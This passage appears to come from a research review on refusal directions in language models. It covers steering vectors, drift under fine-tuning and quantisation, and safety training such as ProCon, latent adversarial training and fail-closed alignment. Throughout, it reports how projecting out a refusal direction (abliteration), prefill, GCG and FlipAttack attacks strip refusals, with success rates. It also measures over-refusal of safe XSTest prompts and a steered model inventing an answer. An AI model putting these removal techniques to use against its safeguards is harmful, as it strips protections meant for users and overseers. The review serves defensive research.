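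This helps explain how vectors with a low cosine similarity can have the same effect. Cosine similarity counts all the entries, including those that barely affect refusal. Suppose only the first of three entries affects refusal. The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.1, but adding either changes refusal by the same amount. Conversely, the vectors (1, 10, 0) and (−1, 10, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 but push refusal in opposite directions.

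The circuit results cover only vectors applied at the same layer, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They do not show that a circuit stays the same after an update.

### Directions that change the reason for refusing

Two directions can cause the same number of refusals but lead a model to give different reasons for them. Joad and colleagues asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady. When steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma replied that it was an AI and could not steal. It replied that it did not understand the question and asked for more context when steered along the direction for incomplete requests. The differences were less clear in Llama, which most often cited safety when it refused under steering along the first direction.

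These differences could come from the topics of the prompts rather than the kind of refusal. To check, the researchers rewrote a set of unsafe prompts as requests on the same topics for things the model cannot do. When steered with the direction computed from the rewritten prompts, Gemma cited its limitations in 26 of 50 responses, up from 6 without steering. But two of the six kinds of rewriting had no such effect, so the separation is only partial.

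*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* changed the wording of refusals that Gemma 2 9B already gave to questions about itself, such as what its system prompt was. Adding a harmful-content direction raised the rate of safety-related words and phrases from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while the model still refused at least 80% of the time. Random directions of the same size had no such effect. Adding a self-reference direction when the prompts were harmful had a much smaller effect. Each measurement used only ten prompts. The word list also included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so the reasons the model gave for refusing may have changed less than the measured rate suggests.

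A steering method that still produces the right number of refusals after an update could therefore give users the wrong reason for them. For example, the model might tell a user that a question is dangerous when it is only incomplete.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions the model cannot answer. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had one unsafe prompt, one unanswerable prompt (for instance, about something fictional), and two versions that the model should answer.

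In three chat models and versions of them with extra refusal training, the two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. A classifier trained to separate unsafe prompts from their safe versions also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. But a classifier trained on the questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on the unsafe and safe prompts, where guessing would give 50%.

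Signals specific to each kind of refusal became strong only in the last layers. Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. This would explain why different directions can cause the same refusals with different wording.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found much less overlap. They computed directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and unsafe requests in Qwen3-4B. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine similarities between the directions were 0.09 to 0.19.

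Steering along one direction still affected other kinds of refusal, but unevenly. Subtracting the direction for ambiguous questions made the model less willing to admit missing knowledge, but had little effect on safety refusals. Subtracting the safety direction also made the model less willing to admit missing knowledge. When asked who played a character who does not exist, the unsteered model said it was unsure, while the steered model named an invented actress. A developer who reduces safety refusals should therefore check whether the model has started making up answers.

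### What an angle reveals about an update

The two studies of missing knowledge compared similar kinds of refusal, but one found a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 between the knowledge and safety directions and the other found 0.19. They used different models and layers. Son and colleagues also matched the topics of their unsafe and unanswerable prompts, while Itai and colleagues took the two sets of prompts from separate datasets.

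Estimates of the similarity between over-refusal and harmful-refusal directions vary even more. Joad and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.10 in Gemma 2 9B, while Maskey and colleagues had found 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B.

The choice of prompts can affect the similarity, so a developer measuring how far an update has rotated a direction should use the same prompts on both checkpoints. It also helps to know how much the direction varies on one checkpoint when the prompts change. Joad and colleagues' repeated samples had average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, so a fall to 0.5 after an update would be a real change in the direction.

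Even if the refusal direction has really changed, the old vector may still feed the same circuit, and adding it may then work as well as before, perhaps at a different strength. High similarity between the old and new vectors does not guarantee that steering still works, because the few entries that matter may have changed. To find out, the developer has to steer the new checkpoint and measure refusals, over-refusals and the reasons the model gives.

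Methods that also use a direction to measure prompts, such as CAST and AdaSteer, have less room for error. They take the measurement before the later layers run, so a shared circuit cannot correct a wrong measurement.

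## Ordinary fine-tuning and the drift of the refusal direction

Developers often fine-tune a chat model on harmless data to improve it at a particular task, but the model may then refuse fewer harmful requests. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, found that the refusal direction rotates during such training. They consider this drift one cause of the lost refusals, and their results fit that explanation but do not rule out others.

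Drift also means that a stored refusal vector no longer points exactly along the model's new refusal direction. Few researchers have tested old vectors on new checkpoints, but in the available tests, adding an old vector has generally worked better than projecting it out.

### How far the direction moves, and when

Du and colleagues fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca. They trained with LoRA for ten epochs (passes through the data). At several checkpoints they recomputed the difference in means at the last token of the prompt and measured its cosine similarity to the original at each layer.

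The direction drifted in all three models, most in the first epoch and little in the last five. In the two Llama models, drift tended to increase with depth. In Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers, although it was also large in the layers near the output. Du and colleagues plot the drift but give no values in the text.

They suggest that most of the drift happens early because the model's error on the new data is highest then, so training changes the weights most. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

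The models became much less safe during the same training. Du and colleagues tested two sets of plain harmful requests and four sets of disguised ones, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no typical refusal phrase. The average success rate rose from 6% to 61% in Llama 2, from 6% to 71% in Llama 3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2. The rate also rose on AdvBench's plain requests, where it went from 2% to 31% in Llama 2.

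### Holding activations in place during training

Du and colleagues' remedy, ProCon (short for projection constraint), penalises training for moving activations along the original refusal direction. Before training, it records the position z₀ = r·x of each token's activation x, for every token of the training answers and at every layer. During training it compares the current position, z, with the recorded one:

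L_ProCon = average over examples of the sum of |z − z₀| over all layers and answer tokens

L = L_task + αL_ProCon

L_task is the ordinary training loss, and α sets the weight of the penalty. If one activation moves from position 2 to position 5 along r, its penalty is 3, which adds 0.3 to the total loss when α is 0.1 and 6 when α is 2. Movement perpendicular to r adds no penalty, so the model can still learn the task.

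A light penalty (α of 0.1 or 0.2) barely affected learning but gave refusals limited protection, while a heavy one (1 or 2) protected them better but reduced the improvement on reasoning problems. Since most of the drift comes early, Du and colleagues applied the heavy penalty during a warm-up stage and then ran the ordinary ten epochs without it. The Llama models needed about four warm-up epochs and Qwen2 about sixteen.

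They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples to the training data. Ordinary training prompts are nearly all harmless, so they give the penalty little information about the harmful end of the direction. With the safety examples, half as many warm-up epochs were usually enough.

The table shows average attack success rates.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Light penalty throughout | Heavy penalty in warm-up | Warm-up plus safety examples |
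| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

In all these versions, accuracy on the reasoning problems stayed within one point of ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers put 100 harmful examples into Llama 2's training data, the full method reduced attack success from 67% to 15%.

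Some of the improvement in the last column comes from the safety examples themselves, which reduced attack success in Llama 2 to 35% when used without any penalty. Du and colleagues do not report the same comparison for Llama 3, where adding the examples to the warm-up method made the largest difference.

ProCon measures positions along a direction fixed before training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which describes another safety training method, also uses a fixed direction, because one recomputed during fine-tuning proved "very unstable". To reduce over-refusal, *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) instead alternates between recomputing the refusal vector and training the model.

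### Whether drift causes the loss of safety

ProCon reduced both drift and attack success in all three models, which is the best evidence that drift matters. The models learned the reasoning task about as well as they did without ProCon, so it did not work simply by preventing learning. Applying the penalty at every layer also protected Llama 2 better than applying it only at the last layer (29% attack success compared with 48%).

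However, the penalty acts on the positions of activations, not on the angle of the refusal direction. Suppose a model refuses when an activation's position along r is above 4, and harmful prompts average 5 while harmless ones average 1. If fine-tuning moves every activation down by 2, the averages become 3 and −1, and the model stops refusing typical harmful prompts. The difference between the averages is still 4, so the direction has not drifted. ProCon would penalise this shift too, so some or all of its benefit could come from preventing such shifts.

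Du and colleagues don't report a control that applies an equally strong penalty along a random direction, which would show whether the refusal direction is special. They compared ProCon with SWAT, which protects safety by shifting early learning toward less sensitive parts of the model. SWAT does not use the refusal direction, yet without safety examples it protected Llama 3 slightly better than ProCon's warm-up did (31% attack success compared with 38%).

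*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found a similar association in coding models. Fine-tuning five models on harmful data reduced the probability that they would begin with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. A defence applied during training restored much of this in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, raising the probability from 0.05 to 0.59. With the defence, directions related to harmfulness also stayed closer to the original model's, but this could be a by-product, because the defence trained the refusals directly.

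ProCon therefore shows that limiting movement along the refusal direction protects refusals, but not that rotation is what removes them. A more direct test would reverse only the rotation and check whether the refusals return.

### What drift does to an old vector

Let r_old and r_new be the old and new refusal directions, each scaled to length one, with a cosine similarity of c. The old direction can be split into a part along the new one and a part along a perpendicular direction s, also of length one:

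r_old = c r_new + √(1 − c²) s

Adding αr_old therefore moves the activation by αc along the new direction, which is c times the intended amount. It also moves the activation by α√(1 − c²) perpendicular to that direction.

Projecting out r_old loses more of the effect, because the cosine c between r_old and r_new enters twice, once in measuring the component and once in removing it. If an activation has a component p along r_new, that component contributes pc along r_old. Projecting out r_old subtracts this contribution, which reduces the component along r_new by only pc².

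For example, let r_new be (1, 0) and r_old be (0.8, 0.6), so that c is 0.8. Adding 5r_old to an activation at (5, 0) gives (9, 3), whereas adding 5r_new would give (10, 0). Projecting r_old out of the original activation gives (1.8, −2.4), so 36% of the original component along r_new remains.

The table also shows how much stronger the steering must be to restore the full push, and how large the sideways shift then becomes compared with the original push.

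| Cosine similarity | Push kept when adding | Component removed when projecting out | Strength needed for full push | Sideways shift at that strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | 1.05 times | 0.33 times |
| 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 1.25 times | 0.75 times |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 2 times | 1.73 times |
| 0.2 | 20% | 4% | 5 times | 4.90 times |

When the cosine similarity between the old and new refusal directions is 0.5, a developer steering with the old direction can double the strength to move the activation as far towards refusal as it did before fine-tuning. But the activation then moves even further at right angles to the new direction, which could damage the answer.

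These figures assume that refusal depends only on the activation's position along r_new, that the layer is still the right one, and that the shift required is the same size as before. The figures for projecting out also assume that the activation has no component along s. The first assumption may make the estimates too pessimistic, since directions separated by a large angle can have similar steering effects. The assumption about s can cause errors either way, because a component along s changes how much of r_old is subtracted.

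### Tests of old vectors on new models

The most detailed test transfers directions between models separated by a larger change than ordinary fine-tuning. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind ProCon, compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Tülu 3 SFT (the base model fine-tuned on example answers) and Meta's Instruct model. The last two both come from the base model, and neither comes from the other.

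The researchers added each direction while the models answered 100 harmless prompts, and projected it out while they answered 100 harmful ones.

| Steered model | Source of the direction | Harmless prompts refused after adding | Harmful prompts refused after projecting out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 SFT | None | 1% | 99% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | Itself | 100% | 79% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | Base | 85% | 99% |
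| Instruct | None | 0% | 98% |
| Instruct | Itself | 100% | 1% |
| Instruct | Tülu 3 SFT | 98% | 36% |
| Instruct | Base | 8% | 95% |

The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two. Adding it still made the Tülu model refuse most harmless prompts, but had almost no effect on Instruct. In Instruct, the Tülu direction worked nearly as well as Instruct's own when added, but much less well when projected out. Both results fit the calculation's prediction that drift weakens adding less than projecting out, although the base direction worked better in Tülu than such a low cosine would suggest.

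The base model's refusal direction also worked poorly in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Adding it made the model refuse 9% of harmless prompts, compared with 75% for the chat model's own direction. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the figures were 27% and 68%. A developer therefore can't expect a refusal direction from a base model to work after full chat training.

The closest test of ordinary fine-tuning uses a version of Llama 2 7B Chat that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical data. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, compared the original model's refusal direction with the medical model's own. They built each direction into the attention and MLP weights of one layer:

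W′ = W + αrrᵀW

A block's output h = Wx becomes h′ = h + α(r·h)r. This is steering with a strength that depends on how far the output already lies along r.

The original direction worked better than the new one. It reduced the success rate of GCG attacks from 31% to 4% when applied at the layer where the researchers had found the medical model's direction, while the medical model's own direction reduced it only to 25% there. The original direction was less effective at its original layer, where it reduced the rate to 20%. An old vector can therefore remain useful even if it needs to be applied at a different layer.

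The experiment covered only one model, which still refused every plain harmful request before steering. It therefore shows that an old direction can strengthen resistance to attacks, but not that it can restore lost refusals of plain requests. The comparison also used the same strengths for both directions, which may not have suited them equally, and did not measure over-refusal.

With SPECTRA, Chhabra and colleagues then limited the change to the part of each block's output that is most active on harmful prompts, again using the original model's direction. They report much better safety across medical, legal and financial versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2, with almost no change in false refusals.

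Vectors for other behaviours also keep only part of their effect after fine-tuning. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to improve maths reasoning usually kept about 30% to 70% of their benefit when moved between related models.

No one appears to have published the full test a developer would want for an added refusal vector. The test would measure how far the refusal direction drifts after ordinary fine-tuning, add the old vector to the fine-tuned model at several strengths, and count refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

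### Quantisation

Quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's weights at lower precision (typically 8 or 4 bits per weight instead of 16), barely rotates the refusal direction. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, recomputed the direction in quantised copies of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They found it at the same layer and token position as before, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.99. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, was more disruptive. When the researchers pruned half the weights, the best layer or token position for the direction changed in four of five cases.

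A model's refusals can change even when its refusal direction barely does. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 35% of disguised harmful requests after quantisation, down from 45%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful answers that had been started for it 24% of the time, up from 18%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change, and neither did 8-bit copies of the three models.

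Kaya also changed the weights by random amounts as large as the rounding errors, and the effects averaged close to zero. Reversing the rounding errors themselves tended to reverse the change in behaviour, so the pattern of the errors matters as well as their size. Positions along the original refusal direction did not reliably predict which copies would behave differently.

The cache that stores attention information about earlier tokens can be quantised too. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that storing it at 3 bits caused 8.2 times as much error along the refusal direction in Qwen 2.5 7B as in Mistral 7B, so a developer would need to check the cache setting as well as the weights.

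Evidence on whether old vectors still steer quantised models comes from behaviours other than refusal. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) recomputed vectors for sentiment and answer length in quantised models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new vectors had cosine similarities with the originals of at least 0.989 at 8 bits and 0.945 at 4 bits. By the calculation above, adding an old vector with a similarity of 0.945 would keep about 95% of the push along the new vector, but they did not try this.

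*One Vector or Many?* (2026) tested whether steering fitted on full-precision models still works after they are quantised, using a more elaborate steering method to reduce toxic text. It removed about 90% of the quantised models' toxicity, as did steering refitted on the quantised models. No one appears to have run the same test with a refusal vector.

### Merging and reinforcement learning

Merging combines the weights of several models, or adds a stored change in weights to one of them. No one appears to have published a measurement of how merging affects a refusal direction. In the ProCon study, Du, Fan and colleagues tested three merging methods as ways to restore safety, but did not report the merged models' refusal directions. The methods reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 from 61% to between 43% and 49%, and one of them lowered reasoning accuracy by almost nine points.

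The same gap exists for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its own answers over others. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared refusal directions after several kinds of training but left out online reinforcement learning, because it produces new training data as it runs and would have made the comparison uneven.

Two studies of behaviours other than refusal give different impressions of how much reinforcement learning changes a model. Both used GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same prompt. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed SAE features through 13 checkpoints and found small, gradual changes, mostly in about ten features and in the later layers. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), after training, the direction separating reasoning from memorisation had an average cosine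 similarity of only 0.45 with the original direction, and it changed most in the middle layers.

These results can both be right. If two means start close together, small shifts in them can rotate the difference between them by a large angle. An old refusal vector therefore may not be safe to reuse after reinforcement learning, even if the features have changed only slightly.

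## Safety training that changes how refusal is stored

Ordinary fine-tuning rotates the refusal direction as a side effect, but some safety training makes deeper changes to how a model stores refusal, often on purpose. Anyone who has a model's weights can project out its refusal direction and stop most refusals, so researchers have tried to train models that keep refusing after that direction is removed. Spreading refusal over several directions might achieve this, but some training seems to concentrate refusal instead.

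Nearly all the studies measure what happens when someone removes a direction. A developer who steers by adding a vector needs different evidence, and there is much less of it.

### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training disturbs a model's input so that the model makes mistakes, then trains it to respond correctly anyway. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so researchers often disturb the embeddings, which are the starting vectors for the tokens. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead disturbs the activations at a later layer. Each step first finds the disturbance δ, up to a maximum length ε, that most increases the model's error. It then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error with that disturbance in place:

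minimise over θ: the sum over examples of max L(h + δ, y), for all δ with |δ| ≤ ε

Here h is the activation, y is the correct response and L is the error.

Suppose a model refuses when an activation's position along the refusal direction is above 4, and a harmful prompt's activation is at 5. A disturbance of length 2 can move it to 3, and the model then answers. Training could fix this by moving harmful prompts to 7, since the same disturbance could only lower them to 5, or by making refusal depend on other directions too. Only the second fix would help against projecting out the refusal direction, which sets the position to zero whatever it was before.

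*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Llama 2 7B: the original chat model, a copy with adversarial training on its embeddings, and a copy with latent adversarial training at layer 4. It uses 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to measure how the differences in activation are distributed over perpendicular directions.

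After LAT, the two main directions accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with about 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding training. The researchers had expected LAT to spread refusal out instead. Most of the increase over the original came from the second direction, whose share rose from 5% to 20%, while the main direction's share rose only from 49% to 54%. The refusal signal therefore became more two-dimensional as well as more concentrated.

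The researchers then projected out difference-in-means vectors while the models answered 520 harmful requests. The table shows how many requests each model still refused. A dash means the researchers did not report that combination.

| Model tested | Original model's vector | Embedding-trained model's vector | LAT model's vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 20.4% | – | 10.8% |
| Embedding-trained | 24.0% | 38.1% | 13.7% |
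| LAT | 25.8% | – | 16.9% |

When each model's own vector was projected out, the embedding-trained model refused most often (38.1%), followed by the original (20.4%) and the LAT model (16.9%). The 95% confidence intervals for the original (16.9% to 23.9%) and the LAT model (13.7% to 20.1%) overlap, so the experiment does not establish that LAT made the model weaker than the original.

The LAT model's vector removed the most refusals in all three models, including the original, where it worked better than the original's own vector. It lowered the embedding-trained model's refusal rate to 13.7%, so that model seems less resistant than it did when tested with its own vector. The embedding-trained model's own vector was apparently a poor estimate of the direction that controls its refusals. A test that uses only a model's own vector can therefore make refusal look more robust than it is.

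A refusal vector from the original model lost some of its effect after LAT. The LAT model still refused 25.8% of requests when steered with that vector, compared with 16.9% when steered with one computed from the LAT model itself. The old vector must still have removed most refusals, so LAT had not entirely changed how the model stores refusal.

Abbas and colleagues tested one training run of each kind, using Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. Their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs. The researchers also did not test adding any of the vectors.

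### Fail-closed alignment

A fail-closed system stays safe when part of it breaks, like a door that stays locked in a power cut. Coalson and Hong (2026) argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that ordinary refusal fails open. A chat model may have a cone of refusal directions, but removing one well-chosen direction can still stop most refusals.

Their method, published in February 2026, trains a model to refuse in new ways while its existing ways are blocked:

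1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, starting from the difference in means and improving it by optimisation.
2. Add this direction to a list, and project every direction on the list out of the activations for harmful prompts, at all layers and tokens.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful prompts with those directions missing. On harmless prompts, leave the activations alone and keep the model's predictions close to the original's.
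4. Repeat with the newly trained model.

The projection removes all the listed directions together:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the directions on the list. Suppose the list contains (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). They span the first two axes, so projecting them out turns (3, 4, 5) into (0, 0, 5), and the model has to learn to refuse using the third number. Projecting out only the newest direction would let the model use an older one for refusal again.

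Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds of training, each with 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless prompts. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest attack success rate on 50 separate harmful prompts. The original model wrote nearly all the training responses so that the new refusals would resemble its own.

The table shows the average success rate of six kinds of attack against each of five models, and the share of 50 safe XSTest prompts that each model answered.

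| Model | Attack success: before | After | Safe prompts answered: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

The main drawback was over-refusal, which was small in some models but large in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Over-refusal may be higher than measured, because the training data included 200 other XSTest prompts, and the models may refuse more on a test written in an unfamiliar style. Accuracy on six general tests fell by less than one point in every model. Scores for conversation quality fell by 0.3 to 0.5 on a ten-point scale in four models and rose slightly in Qwen.

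The method protects against some attacks better than others. If an attacker can write the first few words of the answer, Llama 3 8B still continues it with harmful content at least 83% of the time. In Gemma 2 9B, 21.5% of FlipAttack attempts succeed, down from 82%.

### Other training against removal

Several related methods also train models to refuse when the usual refusal signal is missing or less distinctive:

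- ReFAT, from Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, removes the refusal direction during part of safety training and recomputes it every four updates.
- DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removes the direction at random layers and tokens and also trains the model to refuse after a harmful answer has begun.
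- Extended-refusal training, from Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, replaces short refusals with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason.

All three made removal less effective. In Llama 3 8B, ReFAT reduced the rate of harmful answers after removal from 53% to 10%. Models with extended-refusal training still refused 91% to 97% of harmful questions after removal, compared with 14% to 21% for the original models. However, the judge in that study classified responses as safe or unsafe, so a response that gave only the neutral overview might have counted as a refusal.

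Coalson and Hong compared several kinds of training by projecting out a refusal direction and counting harmful answers. The table averages their results for the difference in means and for a direction found by optimisation.

| Model | Original | Adversarial training on embeddings | LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.0% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
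| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 6.8% | 37.5% | 26.8% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.0% | 0.8% | 46.8% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.0% | 12.5% | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.0% |

LAT made every model more resistant to removal than the original in Coalson and Hong's tests, unlike in Abbas and colleagues' experiment, possibly because the two studies used different forms of LAT. Abbas and colleagues used disturbances that increased the model's error in general, while Coalson and Hong used disturbances meant to produce particular harmful answers. The second form helped only slightly in Yu and colleagues' test of a Llama 3 8B model, reducing harmful answers from 53% to 45%. Adversarial training on embeddings resisted removal better than LAT on average in Coalson and Hong's tests, as it had in Abbas and colleagues' experiment with each model's own vector.

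Fail-closed training made models the most resistant, on average, to the removal of one refusal direction, but adversarial training on embeddings did slightly better in Llama 3 8B. This resistance therefore does not prove that a model has several independent ways to refuse. Better evidence comes from removing all ten directions found during Llama 3 8B's fail-closed training, the first of which came from the original model. Harmful answers rose only from 0% to 1%, compared with a rise to 97% in a version trained with only the newest direction blocked in each round.

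Some safety training hardly affects the removal of refusals. Circuit breakers train a model to disrupt the activations that lead to harmful answers. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, found that Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B had almost the same refusal scores after removal whether or not they had this training.

### Repetitive refusals and concentrated directions

The wording of the refusals a model is trained on may help explain why refusal becomes concentrated. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied this in OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

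Training a model to begin a refusal with token r pushes its final activation in the direction

w_r − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

Here w_r is the vector the model uses to score the target token, and the sum is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. If every refusal begins with "I", every example pushes towards the same w_r, whereas varied openings push in more directions.

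Labunets measured this spread by stable rank, which divides the total squared size of a set of vectors by the part that lies along their main direction. A stable rank of 1 means that all the vectors lie along one line. For the tokens that open the training refusals, it has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

The stable rank is 2 if half the refusals begin with "I", and 16 if 16 openings are equally common. The stable rank of the model's activations is much lower and changes less, because the activations also depend on the model's own predictions and earlier layers.

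In one experiment, Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between one and 16 different openings for the refusals. More varied openings raised the stable rank of the activations, especially in the middle and later layers, and made removing the refusal direction less effective. Removing it lowered the refusal rate by up to 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 points with 16.

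That is a difference of only seven refusals on 40 questions. Labunets also measured each direction on the same prompts used to test its removal, and did not test removing several directions together. The experiment supports the proposed link between wording and concentration, but only in one small model. It does not show that varied openings alone would be a sufficient defence, and Labunets thinks this is unlikely.

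The released OLMo-2 checkpoints also provide some of the missing evidence about reinforcement learning. Labunets compared the base model with versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The base model had no refusal direction whose removal made much difference. From supervised fine-tuning onwards, including through reinforcement learning, the direction stayed closely aligned with the final model's, but removing it affected refusals much less right after supervised fine-tuning than at the later stages.

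### Adding a vector after safety training

Adding a direction can cause refusals even when removing it doesn't prevent them, so a developer may still be able to add a direction to cause refusals in a model trained to keep refusing after directions are removed.

Coalson and Hong tested this in three of their models after fail-closed training. They added each of the ten directions to the activations for harmless prompts and counted how often the model still answered.

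| Model | Directions that reduced answers below 80% | Directions that reduced answers below 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Some directions kept their steering effect through later rounds of training. The original model's direction is one of the ten, but developers can't assume it is one of the effective ones. The test measured only whether adding a direction makes the model refuse harmless prompts, which is the side effect developers try to avoid. It did not measure whether some steering strength would make the model refuse harmful requests more often without also refusing harmless ones.

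Methods such as CAST also need a direction that can detect harmful prompts. In each of the three models, harmful prompts still produced activations further along seven or eight of the ten directions than harmless prompts did. In Llama 3 8B, the original model's direction was one of these. An old condition vector might therefore still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, but Coalson and Hong did not test old thresholds.

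Fail-closed training could make it harder to reduce refusals. After this training, Gemma 2 9B refused 24% of safe XSTest prompts, and a developer might want to correct this by projecting out part of the refusal signal. But the training makes the model keep refusing when such a signal is missing, even if the developer removed it. Wang and colleagues' false-refusal vector may have the same problem, though neither possibility has been tested.

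Nguyen and colleagues tested adding a vector after different kinds of safety training in more detail. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: on example answers, on example answers with written reasoning about safety, and on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). In all three models, the refusal directions from example answers and from preference training were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning.

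The researchers then steered five layers at a time, choosing either the layers where the refusal direction was largest relative to the activations or the layers with the most causal influence on refusal. Steering the first group worked better. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, it reduced attack success by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the second group. In the Gemma model trained on example answers, the reductions were 8 and 4.6 points. So even with the same base model, the type of safety training changed how much steering could reduce attack success.

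The side effects depended more on the base model. Gemma's MMLU scores stayed stable. In Qwen3 trained on example answers, steering the more effective layers reduced attack success by 28.2 points but also made MMLU scores collapse, so some of the apparent improvement may come from broken answers that the judge counted as safe. In Llama trained on example answers, accuracy on a set of MMLU questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a steering strength of 5 and to zero at 10. Accuracy for the other two Llama versions fell to 4% or less at a strength of 10.

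After preference training, Gemma refused 31.2% of safe XSTest prompts. Subtracting a vector to steer it away from refusal reduced this to 20.4% and made attacks only slightly more successful. The training was not designed to make refusal hard to remove, so the result may not apply to fail-closed models.

Nguyen and colleagues measured each vector on the same model they steered with it, so their results show that safety training affects how well a new vector works, but they don't show whether an old one still works after the training. The cosine similarities suggest that an old vector is more likely to keep working after a switch between training on example answers and preference training than after reasoning is added.

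Siu and colleagues, who developed COSMIC, found that adding a refusal direction reduced attack success by 10% to 20% in models with weak safety training, with little effect on false refusals. Strengthening the direction further had inconsistent effects, so a developer could not rely on a stronger one to compensate for weak training.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes an experiment that takes a direction from a model with new safety training and adds it to the same model without that training. The researchers tried to repeat this in four more models, with partial success. Adding the direction to GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, made it refuse 53% of disguised harmful requests, but the check on harmless prompts failed when the researchers inspected the responses. The amount of false refusal also varied between models.

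Developers who hide the refusal direction might also make it harder for themselves to measure. Truong's method edits a model's weights so that the usual refusal signal appears as random-looking vectors, then adjusts later layers to interpret those vectors correctly. This made removing the direction less effective, but the Gemma model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56% to 34%. A developer who computed a new difference in means on the edited model would have the same difficulty as an attacker. A vector saved before the edit might still work, but Truong did not test adding one.

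Changes in the wording of refusals can also mislead a developer checking whether steering still works. Arditi and colleagues' shortcut of checking a few common opening tokens would miss many refusals from a model trained with 16 different openings, and nearly all those that begin with a neutral overview. The developer would need to judge the whole response when choosing a new vector or testing an old one.

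## Models that reason before they answer

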